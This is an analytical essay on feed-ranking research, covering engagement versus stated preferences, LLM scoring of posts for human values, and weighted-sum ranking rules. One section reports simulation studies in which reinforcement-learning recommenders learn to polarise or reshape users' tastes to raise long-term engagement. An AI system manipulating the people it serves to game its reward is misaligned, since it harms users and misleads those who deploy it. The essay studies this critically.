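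Using hostility to break ties may avoid this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had ordered those tweets at random. When they put the less hostile ones first instead, the list became much less hostile without giving readers extra tweets from their own side. But this adds a judgement about hostility that the users hadn't made, so the ranking is no longer based only on what they asked for. The original result may also be partly due to the small pool of about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if there were more to choose from.

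Research on Facebook by Agan and others, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may favour their own race or religion out of habit but their own party on purpose.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general (56% were Democrats, against 43% in a national survey), and the system they used no longer exists. More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then compared these with the values users said they held. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average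 correlation of 0.30. Among those accounts' posts, X's ranking promoted values that had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues also found that likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. Correlations for likes and reposts were between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies they were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has long given replies more weight than likes, so a user who argues with posts she hates may be causing the ranker to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested causally whether arguing explains the weak correlations, and their data on replies are thin. They had 961 actions by 149 people, and if replies were 6.8% of those,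 as they were of engagement overall, that is about 65 replies.

### Twenty young adults with a gap

Surveys of this kind reveal little about how people explain the difference between what they do and what they say. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who use social media for news. Each participant spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and reacting as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a post from a low-quality source but gave that kind of post one coin or none. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but didn't engage more with the high-quality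 sources.

Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap and had usable interviews from 20 of the rest. Each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. One participant called the engagement feed a "war zone", and most found their own version more satisfying.

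Four people built something close to an engagement feed anyway. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a company. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they ended up with attention-grabbing posts.

Since everyone in the sample had a gap, the study can't show how common gaps are, or whether young adults have larger ones than their parents. The threshold was also low. Ten coins across eight posts is 1.25 each, so a person who spread the coins evenly and tapped on one dubious post could qualify. Because the two tasks used different posts, part of the gap may come from differences between the posts.

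A small sample like this is useful mainly for showing how people reason. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and five mentioned entertainment. Several described compromises, such as allowing some fun as long as it didn't turn into an exchange of insults. The two who couldn't recognise reliable sources are enough to show that a person can sincerely hold a value and still lack the knowledge to apply it.

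The participants' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, so Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers. The Twitter audit is better evidence on this point because its participants judged tweets from their own feeds. Kim's participants chose from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance, and they were choosing for an imaginary person, which may have made it easier to favor variety.

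### Why survey answers mislead too

People like to give answers that make them look good, so few will tell a researcher that they want more celebrity gossip. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce this pressure. But this meant participants said what a feed should be like, which may differ from what they would want to look at themselves.

Answering survey questions is also tiring. Milli and colleagues asked people many questions about each of about twenty tweets, and although they excluded anyone who failed attention checks, they can't rule out that fatigue affected the results. No platform could ask people this many questions about everything they see.

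Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys typically yield orders of magnitude less data than observing what users do. Platforms partly make up for this by training models to predict how a user would answer. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already use such predictions in ranking, and that doing so can help keep users. But the models still have to learn from the few answers people give, and the people who answer may not be typical.

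Even an honest survey answer can be a poor guide to what a feed should show. The nurse may truthfully say that she wants to see each of ten articles about foreign policy, and still be miserable if all ten appear after a late shift. The question "Do you want to see posts like this?" doesn't cover how many or when. Kim's participants cared about the balance of the whole feed, which nobody can judge one post at a time. People can use a slider or an interview to say what they want from the whole feed, but they may still describe an ideal that they don't want enforced all day. Some don't have a settled preference. One participant remarked that people might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else".

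Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable sign of what users value. A platform could ask people after a session how worthwhile it was. If longer sessions get better ratings, engagement is probably a decent guide for that kind of content. If ratings rise with session length and then fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. Behaviour can also give clues. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they may have been staying on impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip videos much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

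This seems a better use of a small number of answers than ranking every post by them. Minimising regret still wouldn't be a good goal, since people who never open the app have no regrets about using it.

### When the feed changes what people want

Surveys don't help if the feed has created the taste they measure, as it may have for the viewer of chess videos. If months of shouting clips have made Daniel like them, his clicks and survey answers will agree, and both will reflect the feed's influence.

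Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain how a recommender can change what users want without anyone intending it. Some companies train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If the reward is long-term engagement, the recommender may be able to increase it by changing users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because people who have them are more predictable. A recommender that moves people towards those tastes gets more engagement later.

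*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to explain user tampering. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, her opinions affect what she clicks on later, and those clicks are the reward. The platform does not observe the opinions directly. In the paper's example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, though only Alice is likely to want an article about federal politics next.

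They then simulated a recommender of political posts that used a standard learning algorithm. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later posts that matched their new views.

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such changes before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how tastes would develop under the new system. They compare the result with changes they regard as safe. One standard is the user's original preferences, and another is the preferences she would develop if recommendations were random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, they give the recommender less credit for choices that would have had little value by these standards.

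They tested this on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

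The long-term recommender looks best when judged only by what users wanted at the time, but their choices had almost no value by the preferences they started with. The penalty fixed most of this problem, though engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

None of this shows that a real platform tampers with its users. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a network far smaller than a real one. Experiments on real people have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side). The study of nearly 5,000 X users, by contrast, suggested that the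 ranked feed shifted political opinions and that the shift persisted after the feed was switched off. Neither result shows whether a ranker had learned to change people because it was rewarded for doing so.

Training recommenders only on immediate engagement may reduce shifts in people's tastes without preventing them. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained this way still shifted tastes, though less than one that optimized for long-term engagement. X's published formula is closer to the short-term approach. Companies also test new rankings on groups of users and keep the ones that bring people back, which could reward changes in taste even if the ranker optimizes only for the next tap.

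Other researchers have proposed designs that make it harder for a recommender to find ways to manipulate users. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies for reward tampering, a related problem in which a system interferes with the source of its own reward, don't work for the manipulation of users. They also argue that companies would have to fundamentally change how they design these recommenders to make them safe.

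The penalty also requires someone to decide which changes are safe. Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will apply to some harmless ones. A woman who comes to love jazz because a music service kept playing it has changed in much the same way as Daniel, and a penalty for moving away from her old tastes would discourage that change too. The service could ask her whether she minds, but her answer would reflect her new taste for jazz.

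## Scoring posts for the values they express

A person's taste for jazz or heated arguments can change in a few months. Values such as caring or tradition tend to change more slowly, so they may give a feed a steadier target. To serve someone who values caring, the system also has to identify which posts express it. This requires a value score, a number that measures how strongly a post expresses a given value.

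To produce these scores, researchers choose a set of values, define each one, have a language model rate posts against the definitions, and compare its ratings with people's. Choices at every step affect which posts a person sees.

### Nineteen values in a circle

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, took their values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who looked for values that people in every society would recognise. As Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whose Values?*, his original theory had ten values and drew on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version has 19, in four groups:

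| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability; universal concern; preservation of nature; tolerance |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; rule conformity; interpersonal conformity; humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; dominance; resources; face |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts; self-directed actions; stimulation; hedonism |

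Some of these names mean little to outsiders. "Face" means protecting one's public image, and "interpersonal conformity" means avoiding upsetting people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed them to users as "reputation" and "respect".

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as caring and universal concern, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thinking, tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose the theory largely for this structure, because any ranking has to favour some values at the expense of others. They argue that most narrower values are versions of these 19, though they don't claim that the list names every value. Other researchers have listed over 200,000 values, rights and duties.

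### From a definition to a number

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives a post's text, pictures and link descriptions, along with definitions of all 19 values and two example posts that the researchers scored by hand. It returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each value. For example, a post in which an Amazon vice-president offers to explain how to get promoted scored 6 for achievement, 5 for self-directed actions and 0 for caring. It also scored 2 for humility, perhaps because the author credits a series of managers.

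A post can score high for a value and still be unpleasant to read. In one hand-scored example, the researchers gave 6 for caring to a post reporting that a child who was carrying a white flag is dead. Someone who asks for more caring posts may hope to see neighbours cooking for each other but get war reports instead, because both fit the definition of caring.

A score of 0 can mean that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. An intolerant rant and a photograph of a cat both score 0 for tolerance, so a user can't use the tolerance score to rank the rant below the photograph. This results from one sentence in the scoring instructions. By contrast, when Epstein and colleagues did a rough first screening of posts with the same model, they told it that a post could reflect a value by supporting or opposing it.

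Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored 212,663 posts in one of their experiments. Each value was absent from most posts, but 94.4% of the posts expressed at least one. Stimulation and hedonism were the most common values.

### Seventy-eight values from six lists

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built a library of values instead of adopting one theory. They combined three well-known systems from the social sciences (Rokeach's value survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's cultural dimensions) with three lists about online platforms: the one by Stray and colleagues, one from a study of what Reddit communities value, and one from a study of how people respond to tourism organisations on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

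This gave them 145 candidate values. They removed values that don't concern the content of a post, that nobody could identify from a single post, or that depend mostly on personal taste, which left 111. Then they had a model label posts from 100 people's feeds and merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more. "Happiness" was merged into "cheerful", for instance. The final library has 78 values.

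Merging correlated values keeps the list manageable, but it can combine values that merely appear together or that the model can't tell apart. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider certain merged values distinct.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each post 0 (absent or unclear), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for the values a user has selected. Some of the definitions it uses still reflect the purpose of the research they came from. Hofstede compared whole countries, so the library defines "individualism" as "the degree to which individuals are integrated into groups", which a post about a close-knit village would seem to fit. The Reddit study collected people's remarks about their communities, so the definition of "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is about commenting on unwanted content. If the model took that definition literally, a user who lowered the weight on this value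 would hide complaints about spam but not the spam itself. The model also receives the value's name, which probably helps it interpret the definition as intended, but both definitions should have been corrected.

### What the error figures mean

Both teams compared the model's scores with ratings by paid American participants.

| | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Kolluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
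| Scale | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Posts checked | 4,562, for all 19 values | About 30 for each of 12 values |
| People rating each post | At least 4 | 5 |
| Model's mean error | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| One person's mean error | 1.07 | 0.61 |

The mean error is the average distance between a rating and the consensus, which is the average of people's ratings. In both studies the model's ratings were closer to the consensus than a single person's were, though this is less impressive than it sounds.

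A model can match the average rating of a post without matching the rating of the person using the feed. If four people rate a post for caring and answer 0, 2, 4 and 6, the consensus is 3, so a model that answers 3 has no error. The researchers measure human error by comparing each person with the average of the other three. The people who said 0 and 6 are each off by 4, and the other two are each off by 1.33, so the average human error is 2.67. The model has a lower error than all four people, even though none of them gave its answer. If the person who saw no caring in the post asks for a more caring feed, the system will still count the post as moderately caring.

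Because most scores are low, a labeller could also do well on this measure by answering 0 every time. Its error would be about 0.8, based on a rough calculation from the average ratings that Epstein and colleagues report. That is lower than GPT-4o's 0.95, although the labeller would be useless for ranking anything. Neither team reports this comparison. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, and the model again has a lower error than a single person (1.45 compared with 1.74).

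The model's performance also varied between values, which the overall figure doesn't show. Caring and humility were hardest for both the model and people. For stimulation, achievement and personal security, the model was further from the consensus than a single person was.

Kolluri and colleagues also report that their model agreed with people 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present at all. Because rare values would hardly appear in a random sample, they set out to draw equal numbers of posts that the model had scored 0, 1 and 2. This sampling makes "present" a good guess. For "Spam, Reposts, Bots", their figures imply that people found the value in 22 of 31 posts, so marking every post as containing it would have been right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model. The model did much better on national security, where it never flagged a post wrongly but missed about 18%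 of the posts in which people saw the value. Nobody has checked the other 66 values against human ratings in this way.

### How far readers disagree

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used ratings from Epstein and colleagues, who had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts drawn from real X feeds. Participants first had to complete a short training and pass a test on what the values meant.

For each post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by one person's ratings and again by another person's. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

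| What they compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of everyone else's ratings | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on 600 posts that people mostly agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

By this measure, GPT-4o without extra training does worse than another person, although it did better than a person on mean error. The two teams gave it somewhat different instructions, which may explain part of the difference. A model can also be close to the average on every value and still put the values in the wrong order for a particular reader.

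The correlations understate agreement. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, the researchers have to drop the pair, although the two agree perfectly. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlations only to compare methods.

Even so, people often had good reasons to differ. In response to a post warning that a solar storm was about to reach Earth, one participant praised the author for informing others, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights. Another post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought it was about gratitude to those who inspire us, and another wrote, "It is about his success." A single post can express both caring and achievement, even though they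 lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value also helped predict whether they would find it in a post.

Epstein and colleagues adjusted the model to individuals by asking each participant 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study. A statistical model then used the answers to correct the scores. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a smaller gain than from training GPT-4o on what readers generally agree about. A platform would probably want to do the general training first, since users don't have to do anything for it. Both systems use models that are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but no single set of scores can match readers who disagree.

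### Values that no single post has

Some values can't be scored post by post. Kolluri and colleagues dropped "control over your recommender" because it describes the platform, and "diversity of content" because nobody can identify it from one post. They kept only 9 of the 29 Reddit values, and the size of the community was among those they dropped.

Better labelling wouldn't help with diversity, because how much a post adds to the variety of a feed depends on what else is in it. For example, a feed might have two posts about gardening and two about politics, with the diversity of a pair measured by the number of subjects it covers. If each post had its own diversity score, and adding two scores gave the diversity of the pair, the four scores would have to add up to 2, because the gardening pair and the politics pair cover one subject each. But the same posts can also be split into two mixed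 pairs that cover two subjects each, so the same four scores would also have to add up to 4, which is impossible.

The library contains a value called "diversity", but it means appreciating cultural differences. A user who turns it up could get twenty posts in a row praising diversity, which isn't a diverse feed. Stray and colleagues listed "transparency and explainability" as something a recommender should have, but in the library it describes posts that give clear and truthful information about systems. Kolluri and colleagues give "accuracy" as an example of a value they dropped because it needs outside fact-checking, yet it appears in the final library. A model working only from a post can assess whether the author seems concerned with getting facts right, but often can't verify them.

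A platform could rank by post scores alone and call the result value-aligned while leaving out variety, users' control and fairness between creators. It would need to handle these separately, through settings or rules for the finished list, like the one X uses to limit repeated authors. Kolluri and colleagues note that scoring whole feeds would require access to all the candidate posts, which a browser extension like theirs doesn't have.

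### A fixed set or an open library

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that Alexandria doesn't record which values conflict. Schwartz's circle does, so an interface based on it could warn someone who turns up both tradition and independent thinking. But their own system makes little use of this, since users can move each slider independently and the formula that adds up the scores doesn't account for the circle.

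A fixed set fits on one screen and is easier to check, because researchers can collect human ratings for all 19 values at once. However, it has no obvious place for humour, factual accuracy or writing quality, which people might reasonably want from a feed. Alexandria covers these at least roughly but lacks material wealth, which some participants wanted and which Schwartz includes under "resources".

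Anyone can extend an open library by writing a definition. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" in which communities propose values and other people subscribe to them. They leave open whether a committee should review each proposal or the library should accept anything that breaks no rules. They also worry that the library could turn into a set of filters for topics such as sports or pop culture.

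Quality control is the more serious difficulty, because people can write definitions much faster than anyone can test them. A platform could start with a small, thoroughly tested set and mark later additions as untested, so that users would at least know which sliders to trust.

### Culture, irony and writing for the score

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that popular language models tend to reflect values found in Western countries. Their labels may share this bias, which they say is hard to detect without an objective standard for what a post expresses. Comparing the model with American readers of posts from American feeds wouldn't reveal it, because the model and the readers could share assumptions. Schwartz's surveys in many countries don't reveal it either, because people who hold the same values may still interpret a post differently. People in Ohio and in Kerala may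 both value caring and tradition, but when a woman posts that her parents are moving in with her, one group might see mainly caring and the other mainly tradition.

Neither team reports separate results for irony. One post that Epstein and colleagues used to tell readers apart says that everyone buried two years of trauma under the pressures of capitalism, and ends "Probably fine". If people disagree about how far a sarcastic post like this expresses equality, a model will have trouble too. One sample label from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looks like a plain mistake. A post accusing a champion swimmer of doping got 2 out of 6 for interpersonal conformity, the value of not upsetting people.

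The tests probably understate these problems, because both collections of rated posts left out the hardest posts. Epstein and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove about 37% of the public posts they had gathered as too hard to understand, often for lack of context, but a working feed has to rank such posts too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' labels also don't account for who wrote a post, although "great work by the team" means something different from the team's boss than from a customer.

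Creators might also start writing for the classifier. None of these studies could test this, because the people who wrote the posts didn't know they would be scored for values. It seems likely, though, and it may be easier than gaming an engagement feed. A creator can raise a value score just by changing the words, running drafts through a similar model until one scores well, whereas raising predicted engagement requires writing something people would react to. An oil company could score highly on preservation of nature by posting about how much it values wetlands, because the model rates what a post expresses, not what its author does. Epstein and colleagues warn that measuring values could also help advertisers target people with appeals to what they care about, and they suggest mandatory disclosure and a way to opt out.

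If users set their own weights, creators would at least find it harder to write posts that rank well in every user's feed. For example, a sentence about family tradition would raise a post in some feeds and lower it in others.

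## Combining values by weights

When users set their own weights, the system still has to turn weights and value scores into an order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues both do this in the same way that X combines its predicted actions:

score = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Each s is the post's score for one value, and each w is the weight the user sets for that value with a slider. A weight of 1 means "show me much more of this", −1 means "show me much less", and 0 means the value doesn't affect the total. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' version, the sliders move in steps of 0.25, and posts with equal totals stay in the order X gave them. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, a user chooses to raise or lower a value and then sets a strength between 0.1 and 1.

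### A weight as an exchange rate

If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security has a weight of 0.25, a post needs four points of personal security to match one point of tradition. The weights determine how many points of one value equal one point of another. Value scores stop at 6, so a post that is entirely about personal security gets a weighted score of at most 1.5. At that maximum, it ranks above a post with one point of tradition and below a post with two.

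Only the ratios between weights affect the feed, so a user who sets both caring and achievement to 1 gets the same feed as one who sets both to 0.25. To make caring matter more, the user has to set achievement lower than caring. This may surprise people who expect a slider to work like a volume control.

A negative weight lowers a post's score but doesn't filter the post out. Suppose a user sets wealth to −0.5 and caring to 1. A post in which a millionaire poses with a giant cheque for a hospice might score 6 for wealth and 4 for caring. Its total would be 1, which ranks it above every post that expresses neither value. If the user never wants to see millionaires, she needs a separate rule that removes posts about them.

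Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate opposed weights with two users, Jeanne and Jeff. Jeanne wants posts about helping others and fewer about getting ahead, and Jeff wants the reverse. Here are four invented posts, scored from 0 to 6 on three values:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a family after a fire | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A nurse wins an award for her work with children | 4 | 5 | 0 |
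| A former classmate announces a promotion | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A man shows off his new car | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Jeanne sets caring to 1 and the other two values to −1, while Jeff sets caring to −1 and the others to 1.

| Post | Jeanne | Jeff | Jeanne, second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook | 6 (first) | −6 (fourth) | 6 (second) |
| Nurse's award | −1 (second) | 1 (third) | 6.5 (first) |
| Promotion | −7 (third) | 7 (second) | 2 (third) |
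| New car | −8 (fourth) | 8 (first) | −0.5 (fourth) |

Jeff's feed is in the reverse order of Jeanne's, as always happens when one person's weights are the exact negatives of another's. But Jeanne's first settings don't suit her very well. A photograph of a cat would score 0 and rank above the nurse's award, because the award loses more points for achievement than it gains for caring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine that she would also like to hear about her coworkers' accomplishments, so on her second try she sets achievement to 0.5 and wealth to −0.25, and the nurse's award comes first.

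### The post in the middle

Some rankings are impossible to produce with any setting of the sliders. For example, suppose three political posts are scored for accuracy and courtesy. Post A is accurate but abusive (6, 0), Post B is polite but baseless (0, 6), and Post C is fairly accurate and fairly polite (2.5, 2.5). Many people would want to read C first, but no setting of the sliders ranks it first.

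Call the weight on accuracy a and the weight on courtesy b, and let neither be negative. Then:

- A scores 6a.
- B scores 6b.
- C scores 2.5a + 2.5b.

The average of A's and B's scores is 3a + 3b, and the higher of the two can't be below their average. If neither weight is negative, C's score is less than 3a + 3b unless both weights are zero, in which case all three posts tie. So A or B beats C whenever at least one weight is positive and neither is negative. Equal positive weights put C last. If the user sets both sliders to −1, C comes first because it has the smallest total to subtract.

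Ranking posts by the lower of their two scores avoids this problem, because A and B each get 0 and C gets 2.5.

On a graph with accuracy on one axis and courtesy on the other, a weighted sum works like a ruler that slides in from the top right corner at an angle set by the weights. The first post it touches ranks first. C lies behind the straight line between A and B, so the ruler touches A or B before C at every angle. A post at (4, 4) would lie in front of the line and could rank first.

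An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. A, B and C all qualify. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, sets out the general result that any option that wins under positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal options may not win under any weights. Every Pareto-optimal option can win under some set of weights if the options are convex, which roughly means that for any two options there is a third at least as good as a blend of them. Feeds seldom meet this condition, because they choose from a limited list of posts. For example, a blend of A and B would score (3, 3), but perhaps nobody has written a post that scores that well.

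Engineers have long known about this. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the finding to papers from 1985 and 1997.

This limitation matters less for a feed than for a bridge, because an engineer builds one bridge but a feed shows twenty posts, so a post that can't come first may still come second. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and courtesy has a weight of 0.25, C scores 3.125 and comes between A and B. A mixture of extremes is also sometimes fine. Someone who values caring and achievement may be happy with ten posts about each. Accuracy and courtesy are different, because alternating between accurate but abusive posts and polite but inaccurate ones doesn't produce a civil, well-informed discussion. A weighted sum works worst when a user wants two qualities in the same post and the inventory is full of posts that have only one.

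### Four more things a sum gets wrong

Some preferences depend on context. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants certain values, such as caring, only in political posts. A weight on caring adds as much to a post about a rescued dog as to an equally caring post about tax, so the user would also see more caring posts that aren't political. Adding a weight on political content doesn't help, since it moves all political posts up or down together. The system would need a separate score for caring political posts. But 19 values alone make 171 possible pairs, too many to give each a slider, and topics would add more. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people join values with "and" and "or", or describe what they want in ordinary language.

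Sums also count overlapping values twice. Suppose a user sets tradition, caring and universal concern to 1, but thinks of the last two as a single value, kindness. A charity appeal that scores 5 for each of those two gets 10 points, while a post about a village wedding that scores 6 for tradition alone gets 6. She has given kindness about twice the weight she intended. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the problem by merging correlated values, but a pair whose correlation is just below their threshold stays separate. Whoever draws up the list of values therefore affects the ranking too. If a designer splits kindness into five sliders and leaves tradition as one, a user who sets all six equally gives kindness about five times the weight of tradition.

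The scoring scale can also change the order of posts, even when the weights stay the same. Imagine one post that strongly expresses caring and another that weakly expresses caring, tolerance and tradition, with all three weights at 1. On Kolluri and colleagues' scale, a strong expression is worth 2 and a weak one 1, so the second post scores higher, 3 to 2. On Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' scale, a strong expression is worth 6 and the weakest 1, so the first post scores higher, 6 to 3. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) makes a similar complaint about business software, where even managers willing to supply weights find them hard to interpret because the objectives have different scales and units.

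Finally, a weighted sum scores each post without regard to what the user has just read. If ten colleagues congratulate the same prizewinner, each post might score 6 for achievement, and a user who values achievement sees all ten in a row. The tenth post scores as high as the first, even though she already knows about the prize by then.

### Other ways to combine scores

Each of these problems has a known remedy, but the remedies make the feed harder to understand in other ways. The table applies six rules to posts A, B and C. Both values are equally important except under strict priority.

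| Rule | What the user asks for | Which post comes first | What becomes harder to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | "A point of accuracy is worth a point of courtesy" | A and B tie | What a point is, and why good posts in the middle lose |
| Lower score | "I want both in the same post" | C | Why raising a post's better score changes nothing |
| Minimum levels | "At least 2 for each, then the highest total" | C | What a 2 looks like, and where the missing posts went |
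| Strict priority | "Accuracy first, with courtesy only to break ties" | A | Why the courtesy setting hardly does anything |
| Diminishing returns | "The first points count most" | C | How much of one value buys another, since the rate keeps changing |
| Whole-list rules | "No more than five abusive posts in twenty" | Depends on the rest of the list | Why a post is where it is, since its neighbours affect its place |

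Ranking by the lower score fixes the example but would be a poor rule for a whole feed. Each of the 19 values is absent from most posts, so for most pairs of values nearly every post would have a lower score of 0, and the ranking would fall back on X's order. The rule also prefers a post at (1, 1) to one at (6, 0), which is hard to defend. The related weighted Chebyshev method is more flexible. It measures how far a post falls short of the top score on each value, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and ranks posts by their largest result, with the smallest first. With equal weights C wins, because its largest shortfall is 3.5 and the others' is 6. With a high enough weight on accuracy, A wins. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) shows that, for the problems it studies, varying these weights can reach every Pareto-optimal option,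 including those that a weighted sum misses. But users would need some explanation of a slider that sets the penalty on the largest shortfall.

Minimum levels are probably the easiest remedy to explain. Ceyhan notes that people often find a target level easier to interpret than an abstract weight, and a user might say "nothing below 2 for accuracy." The disadvantage is the sharp cutoff, which removes a superb post scored 1.9 and keeps a dull one scored 2, even though the labelling model's typical error is about a whole point. If no post passes, the system also has to relax the limit or show an empty feed.

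Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered but rejected strict priority. They cite Schwartz's view that the trade-offs among all of a person's values represent her better than her top few values do. Strict priority would also give the second value very little influence, since that value would matter only when two posts tie on the first. A user of Kolluri and colleagues' sliders can create strict priority by accident, even though she may think she has asked for a compromise. Scores there stop at 2, so if one value has a weight of 1 and another has 0.4, a single point of the first (1) outweighs the maximum for the second (0.8). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders can't create strict priority between two values with positive weights, because the steepest rate they allow is four to one and their scores go up to 6.

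Diminishing returns can apply within a post or across the list. Within a post, the system could add the square roots of the scores. A and B would then get about 2.4 and C would get about 3.2, because the step from 0 to 1 adds nearly five times as much as the step from 5 to 6. Across the list, each further post about the same value could count for less. If a feed treated values the way X treats repeated authors, a second post with 6 for caring would count as 3.75, and a post with 4 for achievement would rank above it. This would at least space out the ten congratulations.

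Caps and quotas act on the list directly, and they are the only rules here that can guarantee variety.

In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2024) contrast traditional methods, which turn several goals into one number, with many modern ones, which look for a set of interesting solutions. A feed could likewise produce three finished lists and let the user pick one. The user wouldn't need to understand weights, but would have to compare sixty posts, and the choice might not suit the posts available tomorrow.

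Ceyhan, who works for the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, uses a language model to translate a manager's plain-language requests into a rule and its settings. The software then returns a solution for the manager to criticise. In a trial on past assignments of couriers to orders, the model sometimes mistranslated requests, so Ceyhan recommends letting people see and correct the settings. The comparisons with older methods used another language model in place of the manager, so they provide little evidence about how real people would cope.

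For most feeds, a weighted sum with one or two minimum levels and a limit on repetition seems a sensible compromise. It handles post C and the ten congratulations, and a user could still work out roughly why a post appeared. It doesn't handle conditional wishes, which probably have to be stated in words. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend their sum as an interpretable starting point and concede that it can't capture every interaction between values.

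### How much weight a signal deserves

So far a weight has meant how much someone cares about a value. But a sensible weight also depends on how good the score is, and the clearest analysis of this comes from engagement ranking. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how a platform should weight clicks, likes and other behaviour if it wants to show people what they would value on reflection. They consider three properties of each behaviour:

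- Value-faithfulness is how much more the user tends to do it with a better item than with a worse one. People click on good and bad articles alike, but mostly like the good ones.
- Noise is how much the platform's prediction of the behaviour varies by chance, for instance because it has few examples to learn from.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for creators to provoke the behaviour without making anything better. A misleading headline is a cheap way to get clicks.

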